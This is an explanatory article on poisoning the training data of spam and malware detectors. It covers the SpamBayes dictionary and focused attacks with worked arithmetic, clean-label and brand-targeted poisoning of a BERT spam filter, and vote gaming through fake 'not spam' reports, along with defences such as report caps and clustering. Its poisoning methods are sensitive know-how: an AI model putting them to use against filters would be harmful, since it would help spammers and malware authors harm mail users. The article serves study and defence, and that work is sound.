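# Poisoning the retraining data of spam and malware detectors, and the parallel with reward models retrained on a policy's own outputs

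## How spam and malware detectors are retrained, and where attackers can reach them

A spam filter separates unwanted email from legitimate email (ham), and a malware detector does the same with files and apps. Older systems relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, but many detectors now use machine learning to derive their rules from a large collection of past examples. Spam and malware keep changing, so operators retrain the detectors on fresh examples, some of which come from the people the detector is meant to stop. An attack through the training data is called poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

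### From training examples to a verdict

Training starts with emails labeled as spam or ham (legitimate email), or software labeled as malicious or harmless. The detector reduces each item to features, which are properties it can count or check. For an email these are mostly words. For an Android app they include the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extracted all of these from about a million apps in *LAMDA*. A learning algorithm then searches for the function of the features that best reproduces the labels. The detector uses this function to score new items and blocks those that score above a threshold.

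SpamBayes, an open-source filter, shows how training messages turn into a score. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its arithmetic. Let p be the share of the training spam that contains a given word, and q the share of the training ham that contains it. The raw spam score of the word is

p / (p + q)

SpamBayes gives a word that occurs in 8% of the spam and 2% of the ham a score of 0.8. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few messages are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as ham, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure". The word scores depend only on counts of training messages and two preset constants, so anyone who can add messages to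 the training set can change those scores.

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Both errors can be serious. Most users rarely open the spam folder, as Nelson and colleagues point out, so they may never see a legitimate email that is filtered there. A single missed piece of malware can encrypt a company's files.

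### Why an old detector loses accuracy

Learning from past examples works if future items resemble them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and note that an attacker can easily break it. It fails under concept drift, when what good and bad items look like changes over time and the old detector becomes less accurate. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, distinguish changes in the features, in the mix of good and bad items, and in what the features imply about the label. Security researchers usually call all three concept drift, since a limited sample rarely allows anyone to tell them apart. Drift can have innocent causes, such as new functions in a phone's operating system, but malware authors also cause it deliberately by rewriting and disguising their code to escape detection.

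Haque and colleagues measured the decay directly. They trained four kinds of detector on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and then tested them, with no updates at all, on apps from as late as 2025. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had the best overall accuracy on apps from the training period. Its results were:

| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
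| 2013–14 (months kept out of training) | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three detectors missed between 64% and 70% of the malware in the last period. Almost all the lost accuracy comes from false negatives, probably because harmless apps change less than malicious ones. Accuracy varied more than the averages show, falling sharply between 2016 and 2017 and partly recovering for apps from 2019 to 2022. The size of the loss also depends on the dataset. On an older set of Android apps, LightGBM trained on data from 2012 missed 22% of the malware from 2013, 48% from 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018.

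Over a few weeks the picture is much milder. *EMBER2024* (2025) tested detectors on files that first appeared between one and twelve weeks after the newest training file, and they remained accurate. For Android apps, the chance that the detector scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one was about 0.99. (That measure ignores the threshold, so it does not translate into a miss rate.)

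*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three retraining schedules: never, on every new batch of samples, and only when a statistical test signals drift. The drift-triggered schedule was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch, with substantially fewer retrainings. The models classified malware by family and did not have to separate it from harmless software. The team also tuned them on the test data, so the reported accuracies are upper bounds. Using a drift test also gives attackers another component to target.

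### One retraining cycle

Outsiders have the most freedom at the start of the cycle, when new items arrive. Anyone can write to an email address. Many malware samples are collected through VirusTotal, a public service that checks each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus scanners. Any user can upload a file, by hand or by script. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results go to both the submitter and the participating antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products. VirusTotal says that, from the start, these companies have also received new samples in exchange for their scanners' verdicts. Malware developers are among the uploaders, and *Trident* (2026) reports that they often submit early versions of their work to public detection tools.

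Next the operator selects which items to train on. A small organisation may use all its mail. Another option is to train only on the filter's mistakes. Malware teams tend to use active learning, in which an algorithm picks a small number of samples for experts to label, often ones that look unlike the existing training data or that the current model classifies with low confidence. An outsider does not control the selection rule but can write items to satisfy it, for example by submitting unusual files if those are labelled first.

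The third step attaches labels. Expert labels are the hardest for an outsider to corrupt, and they are also slow and expensive. Alam and colleagues describe long queues for the sandboxes in which analysts run suspicious files, and an even greater shortage of analysts. Operators therefore turn to cheaper sources, most of which give outsiders some influence:

- Other detectors. In *LAMDA*, an app counts as malware if at least four of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did; the researchers discarded the cases in between. An attacker who can sway a few scanners can sway the label.
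- Users. VirusTotal lets its users vote on whether an item is harmful, and email services collect "spam" and "not spam" reports, some of which may come from accounts that spammers control.
- The detector's own output. In pseudo-labelling, a model's confident predictions become the labels for its next round of training.

Pseudo-labelling can go wrong even without an attacker. Once the model mislabels a new kind of malware as harmless, it trains on the mistake and repeats it with more confidence. Alam and colleagues call this self-poisoning. They cite DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector whose accuracy collapsed this way when other researchers retested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps.

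The spam filter SpamAssassin uses one automatic rule to select training messages and label them. By default, a message that scores below 0.1 enters the training data as ham, and one that scores above 12 enters as spam if the header and the body each contribute at least 3 points. This score comes from the filter's other rules and excludes the learning component, which helps prevent that component from training on labels based on its own output. However, a spammer can still get a message labelled as ham, with no human involved, by keeping its score below 0.1.

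The detector is then retrained on some or all of the accumulated old and new data. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains its spam filter weekly; Alam and colleagues update their malware detectors monthly. Outsiders normally have no access to the training code, and their influence depends on how much of the data is theirs. The attacker's share of the training set is called the poisoning rate. Keeping old data dilutes each new batch, but it also retains any items the attacker planted earlier.

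A careful operator tests the retrained detector before releasing it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, suggested a test set of known attacks, variants of them and some random items that resemble them. If the retrained detector suddenly misses many of these, someone may have tampered with its training. Outsiders have little direct influence on this test as long as the operator assembles the test set separately from the incoming stream. They regain some influence once the detector is in service, because its verdicts are often visible. A spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox, and VirusTotal displays each scanner's verdict on a submitted file. Attackers can use what they learn to design the items they send for the next retraining cycle.

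### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified such attacks along three axes in papers from 2006 and 2010, and their vocabulary is still the usual starting point.

The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. A causative attack changes the detector by influencing its training data. In Barreno and colleagues' example, a spammer who plans to advertise with "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends an innocent message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it has learned the innocent text as ham, the advertisement is more likely to get through. An exploratory attack leaves the detector unchanged and looks for inputs that it misclassifies, for instance by replacing typical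 spam words with rarer synonyms. The more common names today are poisoning and evasion, respectively, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, makes the same distinction between feeding a classifier bad training data and sending it specially crafted inputs.

Attacks also differ in the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets bad items accepted, as when the watch advertisement reaches the inbox. An availability attack gets good items blocked, as when a company's offers to its customers end up in their spam folders. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used "availability" for any attack that causes so many errors, in either direction, that the system becomes unusable, but by 2010 they tied the term mainly to false positives. NIST's current taxonomy keeps both categories and adds a third for attacks that extract private information from a model.

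The last axis, specificity, is a matter of degree. A targeted attack aims at particular items. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid might send the customer spam full of the rival's company and product names. An indiscriminate attack aims to worsen the detector's overall performance. For example, an attacker can fill spam with thousands of ordinary words so that the filter begins to block ordinary mail.

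The axes are independent, which gives eight classes. These describe an attack's mechanism and immediate effect, which can differ from the attacker's goal. A spammer may well choose an availability attack to get all their spam through, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail will eventually turn the filter off.

### The contamination assumption

Every causative attack depends on the attacker getting their own items into the training set. Nelson and colleagues named this the contamination assumption and showed that it holds under quite different retraining practices. If the operator trains on all incoming mail, anything the attacker sends goes in. If people label the training messages by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labeled as spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes does not reliably keep them out either, since the attacker may be able to write messages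 that the current filter misclassifies. SpamAssassin's automatic training rule gives attackers another route, and public uploads give them a route into the training data of malware detectors.

Hand labelling limits an attacker's options but does not prevent poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, every planted item is correctly labelled, and its content causes the harm. For example, a message that really is spam can still teach the filter that the word "invoice" is suspicious. Nelson and colleagues worked under this restriction. Their attack messages always entered training as spam, and the attacker could not freely choose the headers. They left open whether someone inspecting the training data by hand would notice and remove the attack messages.

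How much contamination matters is a separate question, and there is an old theoretical answer. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li for an attacker with complete control, labels included, over a fraction β of the training examples. If the defender wants a detector with an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent this once

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 1% errors, the attacker needs just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case bound in a formal model that doesn't fit every real system, and it doesn't show how to carry out an attack. But in experiments with SpamBayes, a much weaker attacker made the filter useless with 1% of the training messages. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

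### Three terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, as NIST defines it, an agent interacts with an environment and learns a policy that maximises its reward. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model being trained, and its outputs are its replies. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on ratings or comparisons of outputs. The reward model scores each output, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. Developers sometimes do a reward-model refresh, in which they retrain the reward model using newly rated outputs of the current policy while that policy is still being trained.

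## Sending crafted spam that the filter learns from

Clean-label poisoning works on a spam filter because people label a whole message, but a word-counting filter applies that label to each word in it. If an attacker sends enough spam written in the vocabulary of ordinary mail, a filter trained on it begins to score legitimate mail that uses the same words as spam. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes in 2008. The SpamBayes formula is short enough that a reader can calculate the damage by hand.

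### How SpamBayes turns word counts into a verdict

In *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, Robinson proposed the raw word score p / (p + q) that SpamBayes uses, where p and q are the shares of the training spam and ham that contain the word. He used shares instead of counts so that mail would not get a higher spam score just because its recipient receives a lot of spam.

He also proposed the smoothing that pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value:

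f = (s·x + n·P) / (s + n)

Here P is the raw score and n is the number of training emails that contain the word. The constant x is the score assumed for a word with no history, and s is the weight given to that assumption. Robinson suggested starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. With those values, a word seen in one spam email and no ham scores 0.75 instead of 1, and a word seen in twenty spam emails and no ham scores 0.98.

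To score a new message, SpamBayes picks the words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the rest with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of several statistical tests:

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f)

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

The sums run over the chosen words. F, the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per word, converts each sum into a number between 0 and 1. Ham words have scores near 0, whose logarithms are large and negative, so a message full of them has H close to 0, S close to 1 and a final score I close to 0. A message full of spam words has H close to 1, S close to 0 and I close to 1.

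If a message contains strong evidence on both sides, H and S are both close to 0 and the final score is about 0.5. Robinson's example is a friend who forwards a spam email while discussing spam. An earlier formula handled such messages badly. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, it scored nearly every message close to 0 or 1, including the ones it got wrong. The newer formula made it possible to give an "unsure" verdict for scores between 0.15 and 0.9.

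That middle band gives an attacker an easier target. Some email programs move "unsure" messages to a separate folder, so a legitimate email can leave the inbox with a score of only 0.16. Other programs leave them in the inbox, where the user has to separate the legitimate ones from the spam. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as one marked "spam".

### A worked example with 101 attack emails

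Suppose an organisation trains SpamBayes on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails. An attacker then sends 101 emails, each containing every word in the dictionary, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam and adds them to the training set. They make up 1% of the training set and about 2% of the spam, but they raise the spam count of every dictionary word by 101 without changing its ham count.

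Take a word that had appeared in 10 ham emails and no spam. Its raw score was 0. Now p is 101/5,101, or about 0.0198, while q is still 10/5,000, or 0.002. The new score is 0.0198 / 0.0218, or about 0.91. A word that had appeared in 200 ham and 10 spam emails moves much less, from about 0.05 to 0.35. The same calculation for a wider range of words gives:

| Ham emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
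|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Rarer words move further because the attack adds roughly 0.02 to p for each word, and the effect depends on how large that is relative to q. It is ten times q for a word in 0.2% of the ham, but half of q for a word in 4% of the ham. The added amount equals q for a word in about 99 of the 5,000 ham emails. Any word that appears in fewer ham emails than that, and had never appeared in spam, now counts as evidence of spam. This includes most surnames, product names and technical terms, which used to be some of the best evidence that a message was legitimate.

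Smoothing offers almost no protection, because it only restrains scores based on a few emails and the attacker has supplied 101. With Robinson's constants, the word from 10 ham emails still scores 0.90. Words with no history score even higher, at 0.995. Before the attack they scored exactly 0.5, so SpamBayes ignored them. A legitimate email that mentions a new client for the first time now contains a word that scores as high as any word in real spam.

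A legitimate email might have twenty informative words, ten that each appeared in 10 ham emails and ten that each appeared in 200. By the formula, the attack raises its score from almost 0 to about 0.97, so SpamBayes marks it as spam. If all twenty words each appeared in 200 ham emails, the score rises only to about 0.20, which is still enough for SpamBayes to mark the email "unsure".

### What earlier tests had found

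Spammers were adding irrelevant words to their emails well before 2008. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described the habit and noted that filters of this kind are "trained by the bad guys". Spammers usually added the words to evade the filter, since innocent words might outweigh the suspicious ones in the same email. Paul Graham, whose work inspired SpamBayes, argued in 2002 that this would rarely succeed, because the words that best mark an email as legitimate are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer cannot guess.

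*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the tests published up to then. Adding random words had mostly failed to get spam delivered, although carefully chosen words sometimes worked. Retraining restored the filters, even if the new training data included the doctored spam. The review also covered a 2004 report closer to the later attack, in which Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

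Graham-Cumming also used the same counts in an attack of his own, meant to let spam through. He sent a filter large numbers of spam emails whose body was a single invented word. Each one increased the total amount of spam without adding to the count of any real spam word, so p fell for all of those words. The filter trained itself on its own verdicts, and headers copied from real spam ensured that it classified the new emails as spam. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra emails to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and the filter could have undone the damage by deleting rarely seen words. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

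The dictionary attack needs far fewer emails because each one raises the spam counts of tens of thousands of words at once. It also avoids Paul Graham's objection, since an attacker who includes every word doesn't need to guess which ones matter to the victim.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues derived the attack from a simple optimisation problem. The attacker sends an email, the victim trains the filter on it as spam, and the filter then scores the next legitimate message. The attacker has at least a vague idea of how likely each word is to appear in that message, and writes the email to maximise the message's expected spam score.

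The best attack email against SpamBayes contains every word that might appear in the victim's email, because each extra word can help the attack and never weakens it. Adding a word does not change the score of any other word, since the filter counts how many emails contain a word and ignores their length. Raising the score of one word also never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nobody can list every word the victim might receive, since that would include every name, misspelling and invented term, but a large word list comes close.

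The team tested the idea on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham emails, built around messages from the energy company Enron. They drew 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and repeatedly trained the filter on nine tenths of these and tested it on the rest. They compared three attacks:

- a simulated optimal attack, which included all possible words;
- a dictionary attack with the 98,568 words of Aspell, an open-source spelling checker;
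- a second dictionary attack with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

With the Usenet list, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of the ham when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages. The team judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The optimal attack soon caused the filter to mark all ham as spam. The Aspell list was longer than the Usenet list but did less damage. The two lists share only about 61,000 words, and the Usenet list adds slang and common misspellings that people use in email. Barreno (2008), a member of the team, reports in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that neither the size of the training set nor its proportion of spam made much difference.

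The attack barely changed how the filter classified real spam, which already scored high, so a spammer gains nothing until the victim turns off the filter or searches the spam folder for lost mail.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular email can do so with much shorter messages. In the optimisation problem, this attacker knows which words the next message will contain, so adding others is pointless. The contractor who wants to block a rival's bid is close to this position because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, bids may follow a template, which makes much of the text easy to guess.

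To measure how much the attacker has to know, the team picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of a target with a fixed probability. The filter had trained on 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and the attacker added 300 more. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's verdict changed to "unsure" or "spam" for 60% of the targets.

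Partial knowledge is effective because including a word in the attack emails raises its score far more than leaving it out lowers it. For example, a word that appears in 1% of the ham and 1% of the spam has a raw score of 0.5. If all 300 attack emails contain it, its score rises to 0.92. If none do, its score falls to 0.47, because the total amount of spam has grown while the number of spam emails containing the word has not. The team plotted the scores of individual words before and after the attack and found large increases for the guessed words and slight decreases for the others.

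The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nelson and colleagues report that 100 attack emails caused 32% of the targets to be misclassified when the attacker guessed half of the words. Barreno's thesis, completed about a month after the paper, gives nearly 100% for what appears to be the same setting. It also reports that 300 attack emails changed the verdict on every target when the attacker knew half the words, and that 75% of the targets ended up as spam. The thesis does not explain why its 100-email figure is higher than the paper's. One possible cause is mismatched headers. Both versions of the attack used headers from real spam, but the thesis mentions that the researchers made sure the fields describing the message format matched the new text. If some of the earlier emails had mismatched fields, SpamBayes may have failed to extract all of their words.

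### How practical the attacks were

The 1% figure understates the size of the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained far more words than all the clean mail combined: 6.4 times as many with the Usenet list and 7 times as many with Aspell. At 1%, the ratio is still more than 3 to 1. An attack email with 90,000 words is about 300 times as long as the average email in the collection, so an administrator who sorted the training data by size would find the attack immediately. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt to a check on size or word distribution, but they did not test how effective the adapted attack would be.

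Spam filter developers were interested in the attack but not alarmed. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared it with the 2004 report he had written with Stern and Shepherd. Mason worked on SpamAssassin, whose learning component resembles SpamBayes, and he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since that report. He wondered how large the emails had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words that a filter learns from each message. He also thought it might be worth adopting the paper's defence, RONI, which rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate. Van Gasse (2008) replied under the same title that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

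Mason's word limit would weaken the dictionary attack considerably. If the filter learns from only 300 words per message, an attacker has to spread a list of 90,000 words over 300 emails, so each word appears in only one of every 300 attack emails. For a word that occurs in no other spam, p then cannot rise above 0.33%, however many emails the attacker sends. The word from 10 ham emails, which reached 0.91 in the worked example, would stay below about 0.63. But words that had never appeared in ham would still score near 1, and an attacker could choose a shorter list of likely words. The limit would also do little against the focused attack, which needs only the words of one email.

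Mason's observation that spammers were not using the attack is only one developer's impression, but it fits their incentives. A spammer who ruins a stranger's filter has to wait for the victim to stop using it, and every other spammer then benefits equally. The contractor who wants to suppress a rival's bid has a much better reason to try, and such an attack would leave few traces because the victim would never see the email.

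SpamBayes was also an unusually exposed target because it relies entirely on its learned word scores, which is one reason the researchers chose it. SpamAssassin uses a similar learner as one component among many, and Barreno accepts that the attacks may have little overall effect on it. But SpamAssassin's automatic training rule would not keep the attack emails out, because an attacker who wants the spam label can make the email look like blatant spam.

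### Tests on neural text classifiers

Modern classifiers do not keep a separate score for each word, so the arithmetic above does not apply to them directly. Tests of poisoning on such filters are harder to find than the use of the word "poisoning" suggests. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), for instance, uses "cross-dataset poisoning" to mean training a filter on one email collection and testing it on another. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on a collection called LingSpam classified 73% to 78% of the Enron emails correctly. This poor result came from a mismatch between two sets of ordinary mail, with no planted messages in either.

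In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did plant messages. They built a spam filter for text messages on BERT, a neural language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Their training spam came from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo, where people post the spam texts they receive, so an attacker could poison the filter by posting false complaints. The 76,577 spam texts came from 60,941 accounts. The researchers assumed that an attacker might control a few hundred accounts, and so considered 5% of the training spam a realistic upper limit for the attacker's share.

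In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker reported ordinary tweets as spam. At a 5% share, the filter's detection rate for real spam fell from 99.5% to 97.9%, but it blocked no more legitimate messages than the 7.5% it blocked without an attack, which is already high for a spam filter. Most of the small loss in detection appeared at a 1% share and grew little as the share rose to 45%, so part of it may come from variation between training runs. The filter began to block many more legitimate messages, about 26% of them, only when the share reached 50%.

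Targeting one brand worked much better. The researchers inserted a well-known brand name, such as "google", at a random place in ordinary tweets and reported these as spam. They tested the filter on 1,000 other tweets with the same name inserted. When 1% of the training spam was poisoned, the filter blocked up to 54% of these test tweets, while its overall accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points. When more than 15% was poisoned, it tended to block them all. Tweets with a stray brand name differ from a company's real text messages, which have a more regular style and might be easier or harder to block.

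These planted tweets carried a false label, so a careful reviewer could have removed them. Li and colleagues then inserted the brand name into genuine spam, so a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing to correct. This attack, which closely resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes, still had a high success rate when the attacker controlled 5% of the training spam or less. It reduced overall accuracy slightly less than the version with ordinary tweets.

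The contrast between the two kinds of attack probably arises because such a model learns to associate shared features with spam. A brand name that recurs in otherwise varied spam is one such feature, whereas a random collection of tweets has none. Li and colleagues did not try an email containing a whole dictionary. It would probably achieve little against a model like theirs, because BERT accepts only a limited length of text. They set the maximum at 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in a related classifier that sorted spam by type, and at that limit nearly all of a 90,000-word message would never enter the training data.

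## Reporting spam as "not spam"

The SpamBayes experiments used correctly labeled emails and poisoned the filter through their wording. Webmail providers such as Gmail and Yahoo Mail get many of their labels from recipients, and anyone can open an account. A spammer can therefore corrupt the labels directly by opening accounts and marking their own spam as legitimate.

### From clicks to labels and reputations

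*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes two ways Google used clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. First, Google combined the clicks with the filter's own verdicts to track how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, such as a server's IP address or a domain. It calculated a reputation score for each source from these statistics, and Gmail immediately labelled any message from a source with a very low score as spam. Second, Google used the clicks as training labels for an algorithm that learned new filtering rules.

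Yahoo Mail also used reputation to let mail through. *Yahoo! SpamGuard* (Libbey, 2004) describes a filter that sent mail from addresses with a good reputation directly to the inbox and mail from those with a bad reputation to the bulk folder. Only mail from unknown or doubtful addresses went on to further filters. A spammer who could give an address a good reputation could therefore get spam into the inbox almost regardless of its wording.

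Providers have to act on reports quickly because, as Taylor and colleagues note, the source and content of a phishing campaign can change hourly. By 2010, Yahoo was retraining its antispam models every few hours, and its mail service made 5 billion deliveries a day to more than 450 million mailboxes (InfoQ, 2010). A false report could therefore influence the filter the same day, before anyone had investigated the account that sent it.

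Most users seldom or never report anything, and those who do report only the filter's mistakes. They click "Report Spam" on spam in the inbox and "Not Spam" on legitimate mail in the spam folder. The provider has to guess the correct label for everything else. If it assumes that the filter was right about every unreported message, and fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam that reaches their inboxes, most copies of that spam enter the training data as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues warn of this error, which can happen without an attacker, and say that Google used several rules of thumb to reduce it when choosing training messages.

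### Voting for one's own spam

Few users contradict a false "not spam" report. Suppose a spammer sends 10,000 messages, 100 of them to accounts the spammer controls, and the filter puts them all in spam folders. The spammer clicks "Not Spam" from the controlled accounts. Most of the other 9,900 recipients never open the folder, and those who do have nothing to correct. Every report on the campaign might then favour the spammer, although 99% of the recipients would disagree. A provider that also counts its filter's own verdicts, as Google did, has some evidence against the spammer, but Taylor and colleagues do not say how the verdicts and user reports were weighted.

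A "not spam" click can also strongly influence a filter. Yahoo's antispam chief, Mark Risher, said in an interview quoted in Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview* that the click "sends a powerful signal to our systems that we've made a mistake". Yahoo used such clicks to avoid blocking the same sender and similar messages in future.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) named this attack vote gaming. In the Berkeley taxonomy it is a causative integrity attack, since it changes the training data to get spam accepted. Libbey's 2004 slides had already listed "gaming issues" under user feedback and described free accounts as disposable. Google found that spammers opened thousands of accounts automatically, mainly to send spam. The spammers got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs from signing up, by passing the images to people who solved them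 for pay or without knowing what they were for.

Microsoft described a much larger operation when it sued Boris Mizhen and several others in June 2010. It alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to manually mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, 2010). The complaint also named DeCaptcher.com, a CAPTCHA-solving service (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*). Mizhen had settled an earlier Hotmail spam case by agreeing to pay Microsoft $2 million. He did not respond to a request for comment on the new case (MediaPost, *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, 2010).

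The votes in that case may also have been used to defend the messages as legitimate. An associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages were not spam, because many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes. Virus Bulletin (2010), a trade publication on malware and spam, reported the suspicion that Mizhen had created those users' accounts for this purpose. Scarrow, then Microsoft's general manager of safety services, wrote that Hotmail was still blocking spam from the scheme, but gave no figure for how much had reached inboxes.

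Gmail faced similar attacks years later. In 2018, Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the attacker tries to shift the classifier's learned boundary between good and bad mail.

His account shows that spammers tried this repeatedly and thought it worth the effort. He does not say how many accounts they used, how much the classifier changed, or whether more spam reached users. Even if the false reports entered the training data, the effect may have been small. Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other components, so a change in one would not necessarily have changed the final verdict.

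### What a cap on reports achieves

Bursztein recommends that providers prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. One way is to cap the number of reports that count from each account. How much a cap helps depends on how many reports honest users file. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) found that the number of emails each user labels roughly follows a power law, with most users labeling very few and a handful labeling a great many.

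As an example, suppose 9,999 honest users file reports on a given day. Of these, 9,000 users file one report each, 900 file 10 each, 90 file 100 each and nine file 1,000 each. Every group contributes 9,000 reports, which makes 36,000 in total. An attacker wants to supply 10% of the reports that count, and can file up to 1,000 a day from each account. If H honest reports count, the attacker needs H/9 false ones. With a cap of k reports per account, the number of accounts needed is

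accounts = H / (9k)

| Cap per account | Honest reports that count | False reports needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 (100%) | 4,000 | 4 |
| 100 | 27,900 (78%) | 3,100 | 31 |
| 10 | 18,990 (53%) | 2,110 | 211 |
| 1 | 9,999 (28%) | 1,111 | 1,111 |

Without a cap, the attacker needs only four accounts. A cap of 10 raises this to 211 but discards nearly half of the honest reports. Tightening the cap further gains less, because it also reduces the honest total that the attacker has to compete with. With a cap of 1 instead of 10, the attacker needs only about five times as many accounts.

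The lost reports matter most at the start of a new spam campaign, when the provider has few labels and the most active users may be the first to notice it. But some of the loss is harmless or even useful. Without a cap, nine people in the example would supply a quarter of all the labels. Users disagree about what counts as spam, especially with newsletters and other bulk mail, so a filter that learned so much from nine people would partly reflect their tastes.

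Bursztein also suggests weights that decline as an account files more reports. If an account's first report counts fully, its second a half, its third a third, and so on, a thousand reports from one account count as only about 7.5 full reports. In the example, the attacker would need 181 accounts, slightly fewer than with a cap of 10, but each would have to file 1,000 reports, or 181,000 in total. Only nine honest users file 1,000 reports per day, so the attack accounts would stand out. They would be harder to spot under a hard cap, because an attacker gains nothing by exceeding it, and an account that files one or ten reports looks like thousands of honest ones.

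Hotmail used a different kind of limit in the 2000s. It asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Hotmail decided how often to ask, so an attacker could not increase an account's influence by clicking more, but could still enrol many accounts as volunteers.

All these limits apply per account, and a spammer can have many accounts. Under a cap of one report per account, a group with 1.1 million accounts could still supply 10% of the reports if 9.9 million honest users each filed one. Caps also increase the demand for accounts, and according to Bursztein, the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the active black markets in accounts and IP addresses. The cost a cap adds to an attack therefore depends on the price of an account, which is low if a spammer can open accounts automatically or take over other people's.

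### Finding accounts that vote together

An account that stays under the cap looks ordinary by itself, so a provider has to look for groups of accounts. Ramachandran and colleagues looked for them in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. The provider was probably Yahoo, since two of the four researchers, Anirban Dasgupta and Kilian Weinberger, worked at Yahoo Research in 2009.

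Spammers in their study used bots, programs that run on hijacked computers, to control large numbers of other people's compromised webmail accounts. They used the accounts both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes caused the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, so providers took longer to block the IP addresses that sent it. That delay lets spammers deliver more mail, even if the filter eventually labels the spam correctly.

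The researchers modelled the attack, used the model to explain why existing detection mechanisms missed it, and developed a detection method based on clustering, which groups accounts by the similarity of their behaviour. In *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Ramachandran (2011) explains that such groups are to be expected because a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network. Many accounts have to support the same spam for their votes to have much effect, and this leaves a pattern in the data. An honest user might rescue one unwanted advertisement by mistake, but thousands of unrelated users are unlikely to rescue mail from the same series of senders.

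The method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues report that it was nearly 10 times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find compromised accounts that send spam.

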